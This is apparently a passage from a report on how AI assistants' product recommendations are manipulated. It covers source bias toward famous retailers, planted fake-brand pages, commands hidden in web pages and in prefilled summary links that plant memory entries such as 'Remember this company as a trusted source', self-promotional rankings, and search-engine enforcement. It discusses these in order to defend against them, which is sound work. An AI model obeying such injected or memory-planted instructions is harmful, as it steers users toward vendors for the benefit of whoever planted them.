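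Song and colleagues also tested two instructions. Telling models that the web address had no relation to the product's price changed the preferred website's share by about 1 point at most. Telling them that the avoided retailer usually had low prices reduced that share by 7 to 23 points. However, the second instruction replaces one assumption with another that may be just as wrong, and the developer must know in advance which retailer the model avoids. Even after the largest reduction, Qwen3.5 27B chose the preferred website about 74% of the time.

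The third remedy was balanced training, in which each website has the better product equally often. Three small models chose Amazon over its rivals in 54% to 63% of equally good pairs before this training and in 50% to 52% afterwards. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, its share fell to between 18% and 25%, so a developer who overcorrects can create the opposite bias.

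Balanced training may also remove useful knowledge, such as which retailers tend to be cheaper. A developer should therefore test the retrained model on incomplete listings too, and check how often its choice turns out to meet the user's requirements.

### The cost to unknown vendors

The defences against planted pages conflict with the remedies for source preference. Putting established publishers first makes it harder for an invented brand to get recommended, but it also strengthens the advantage that famous names have when products are equally good.

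Small vendors would lose most from the prior filter. Based on how often ChatGPT's model named companies without searching in Chen and Koudas's data, the filter would keep a good recommendation about two-thirds of the time if it was for a large home-internet provider, but at most 16% of the time if it was for a small software vendor. Google's model named the same small vendors far more often, so whether the filter kept them would depend on which assistant the architect used.

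An average loss of 68% conceals such differences. To measure them, a developer can include real but little-known companies in the test and calculate

extra loss = share of little-known vendors' good recommendations removed − share of well-known vendors' good recommendations removed

Suppose a defence removes 50% of the good recommendations of little-known vendors and 10% of those of famous ones. The extra loss for little-known vendors is 40 percentage points, even if the defence also removes every fake.

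Checking facts about a vendor, rather than how well known it is, reduces the conflict between screening out invented brands and treating new vendors fairly. An honest new vendor can show that its company exists, provide a working trial version and name customers who will confirm that they use the product. An invented brand can't easily do so. An assistant could look for such evidence before recommending an unfamiliar vendor, and tell the user if it finds none. The checks would take time, and they would not catch a real company that buys fake reviews. A young company may also have little evidence to show at first, though it can work to provide more.

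### Keeping commands out of pages and memory

Developers have a clearer solution to injected instructions, because there is no legitimate reason for a web page to contain orders for the assistant. Microsoft's listed protections for Copilot include content separation (distinguishing the user's instructions from outside material), filtering known attack patterns and monitoring for new ones. The company gives no success rates from before and after it added these protections, so outsiders can't tell how much each one contributed.

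Ye and colleagues found that models rely largely on how a text sounds, so labelling the page text is not enough. A developer also has to train the model to report commands in a page rather than obey them. Keeping the page's structure may also help, as it seemed to in Khodayari and colleagues' tests.

To check such a defence, a developer can take a set of saved pages, add commands to favour a vendor to half of them, and compare how often the assistant names that vendor with and without the commands. The test should include polite requests as well as orders, and also honest pages that discuss prompt injection, which a crude filter would block. Even a defence that perfectly separates commands from page content won't stop a planted review, because the review contains no command.

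Commands in prefilled links need a separate defence, because they arrive in the user's own message. An assistant could mark text that came from a link and refuse to save anything from it until the user confirms. The confirmation should show the exact sentence, such as "Remember this company as a trusted source", and the website that supplied it. A user who only wanted a summary could then refuse.

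Users can already correct some problems afterwards. Copilot lets them view saved memories, delete individual entries or turn memory off, and Microsoft recommends clearing memory from time to time after clicking doubtful links. Clearing everything also deletes real preferences, which users can keep by deleting only the entries they don't recognise. But to do that they have to review their saved memories, and someone who clicked a summary button months ago has no particular reason to.

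### Telling users where a recommendation came from

Disclosure leaves the recommendation in place but gives users a reason to check it. Wen and colleagues suggest a short "Why this answer" panel that links each claim to the page behind it, and a button that shows an answer drawn from other sources. The button would be especially useful when the whole selection comes from one planted list, as long as the other sources aren't copies of that list.

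Many of the pages cited for software questions come from publishers with an obvious commercial interest. *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works, covers 18,084 software questions on Google Search and five AI products. Between 34% and 47% of the ranked lists cited were self-promotional. Of these, 87% put the vendor's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor's connection. The self-promotional share ranged from 12% to 76% depending on the type of software.

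An assistant that only passes on the disclosures on a page would therefore miss most of these cases. It could often detect them by comparing the website's owner with the companies on the list. If the architect's assistant cites a vendor's list that ranks that vendor first, it can add "according to the vendor's own ranking". This label would rarely be wrong, which partly answers the objection that disclosure labels are unreliable.

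A label disclosing a commercial tie can still do harm if users take it to mean the information is false. Wen and colleagues recommend experiments that vary the label's wording and position and measure whether users understand the tie and look at alternatives. They also propose a note that a commercial tie does not make a claim incorrect. A good label should make users more doubtful of weak products without putting them off good ones, so the experiments should include both kinds of product.

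### What Google's enforcement has achieved

In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules cover AI answers. It started a spam update the next month but had not said how it would enforce this part of the policy, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports in August that the most recent update at the time had mainly caught mass-produced AI text. By early October, Google had released four spam updates that year.

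The evidence of their effect is mixed, and most of it comes from people who sell search marketing. *Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) cites research that Google began demoting websites built on self-serving lists in January, and that several software brands lost 29% to 49% of their visibility in ordinary search within weeks. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the typical vendor list has gained traffic since then. Both can be true if Google demoted a few heavy users of the tactic and left most others alone.

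These figures concern ordinary search. For AI answers, the consultant Lily Ray studied responses to 100 business software queries. She found that brands that had ranked themselves first were missing from the recommendations in 83% of the Google AI answers that cited their lists (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Rijo notes that Ray has a commercial stake in the subject, since consultancies like hers sell help to websites that Google has penalised.

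The 83% figure doesn't show that the lists had stopped working, because the same brands might have been missing even more often without them. In data from the vendor Scrunch, reported in Rijo (2026), *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*, AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited its own list and 19% otherwise, and recommendations rose from 4% to 7%. This suggests a brand can gain from publishing a list even if most answers that cite it leave the brand out. But the assistants may have cited the lists more often in answers where they would have named the brand anyway.

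A fall in citations is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose citations of self-ranking lists fell by 38% while citations of independent lists fell by 30% over the same period. For every 100 earlier citations, the self-ranking lists would have 62 left, only 11% fewer than the 70 left for independent lists. Most of the fall would therefore have another cause, such as a general shift away from lists. To measure the effect of an update, an auditor should use the same questions to follow both kinds of list for several weeks before and after it, and record recommendations as well as citations.

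Enforcement can also weaken. In August, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced a change in how Google enforces the policy in the European Economic Area, after discussions with the European Commission. Google warned that a broad reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large platforms, could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its search results. But a search company that can demote publishers at will may also harm honest ones, so security and fair treatment conflict here too.

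### China's campaign and consumer law

Luo and Chen report that, after the television exposé of March 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, included the problem in its 2026 Qinglang campaign, one of a series of internet clean-up drives. They give no figures for the campaign's effect.

Tang and colleagues' audit suggests that the problem persisted in October, when Baidu's Wenxin assistant still often cited pages from a single promotional network. The audit has no comparable measurement from before the campaign, so it can't show whether the network's share of citations had fallen. Repeating the same questions at intervals would at least show whether it is falling now.

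Consumer law lets regulators pursue the vendors and firms that arrange fake reviews. A penalty may discourage the next campaign, but it doesn't remove the text left by the last one. To protect people who use assistants, a regulator should therefore also require the vendor to take the pages down. It should then test whether the recommendations change, because copies can remain on other websites and, as Liu and colleagues found, assistants may go on citing deleted pages for days.

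### Checks before relying on a recommendation

A buyer can avoid the effects of manipulation without proving it happened, by checking whether there are good reasons to choose a product apart from the assistant's recommendation. A few checks take minutes, and each misses something that another may catch.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again several times in new chats, with memory off | A planted memory entry or a chance result | A planted page that most searches return |
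| See who publishes the cited pages | A vendor's own ranking | A concealed payment |
| Look for the study, award or rating itself | Invented evidence | Real evidence that leaves out bad results |
| Find the company, a trial version and some customers | An invented product | Fake reviews of a real product |
| Compare a vendor that the assistant did not name | A preference for familiar names | A weakness that all the vendors share |

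For a returnable $20 purchase, looking at the cited pages is probably enough. The architect choosing software for the whole firm should do all five. Telling the assistant to be sceptical of unknown brands does not replace them, because a similar instruction made most of the closed-source models in FORGE more likely to name the fake. It is more useful to ask for specific facts that the architect can then verify, such as the price per user and the page that states it.

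A procurement team has more at stake and more time. In a fictional example from Microsoft, a summary button plants a cloud provider's name in an assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends that provider to a finance chief, who commits millions to it. To avoid this, the team should write down its requirements before asking any assistant, and use more than one source to find candidates. Professional associations and other firms of the same size may know vendors that the assistants leave out.

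The team should then ask every candidate for the same facts and put them in one table, so that there are no gaps that a model might fill with assumptions about a famous name. If an assistant helps score the candidates, the team can replace their names with letters and change their order between runs. Hiding the names should work well for proposal software, because the models in Chen and Koudas's test never identified the small vendors from their descriptions.

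Before signing, someone on the team should speak to customers the vendor did not select and try the product on a real bid. The team should also ask the vendor for the data behind any claim that influenced the decision, such as a higher win rate. It should put the important promises in the contract, because a vendor may be less willing to guarantee a figure it made up for its website.
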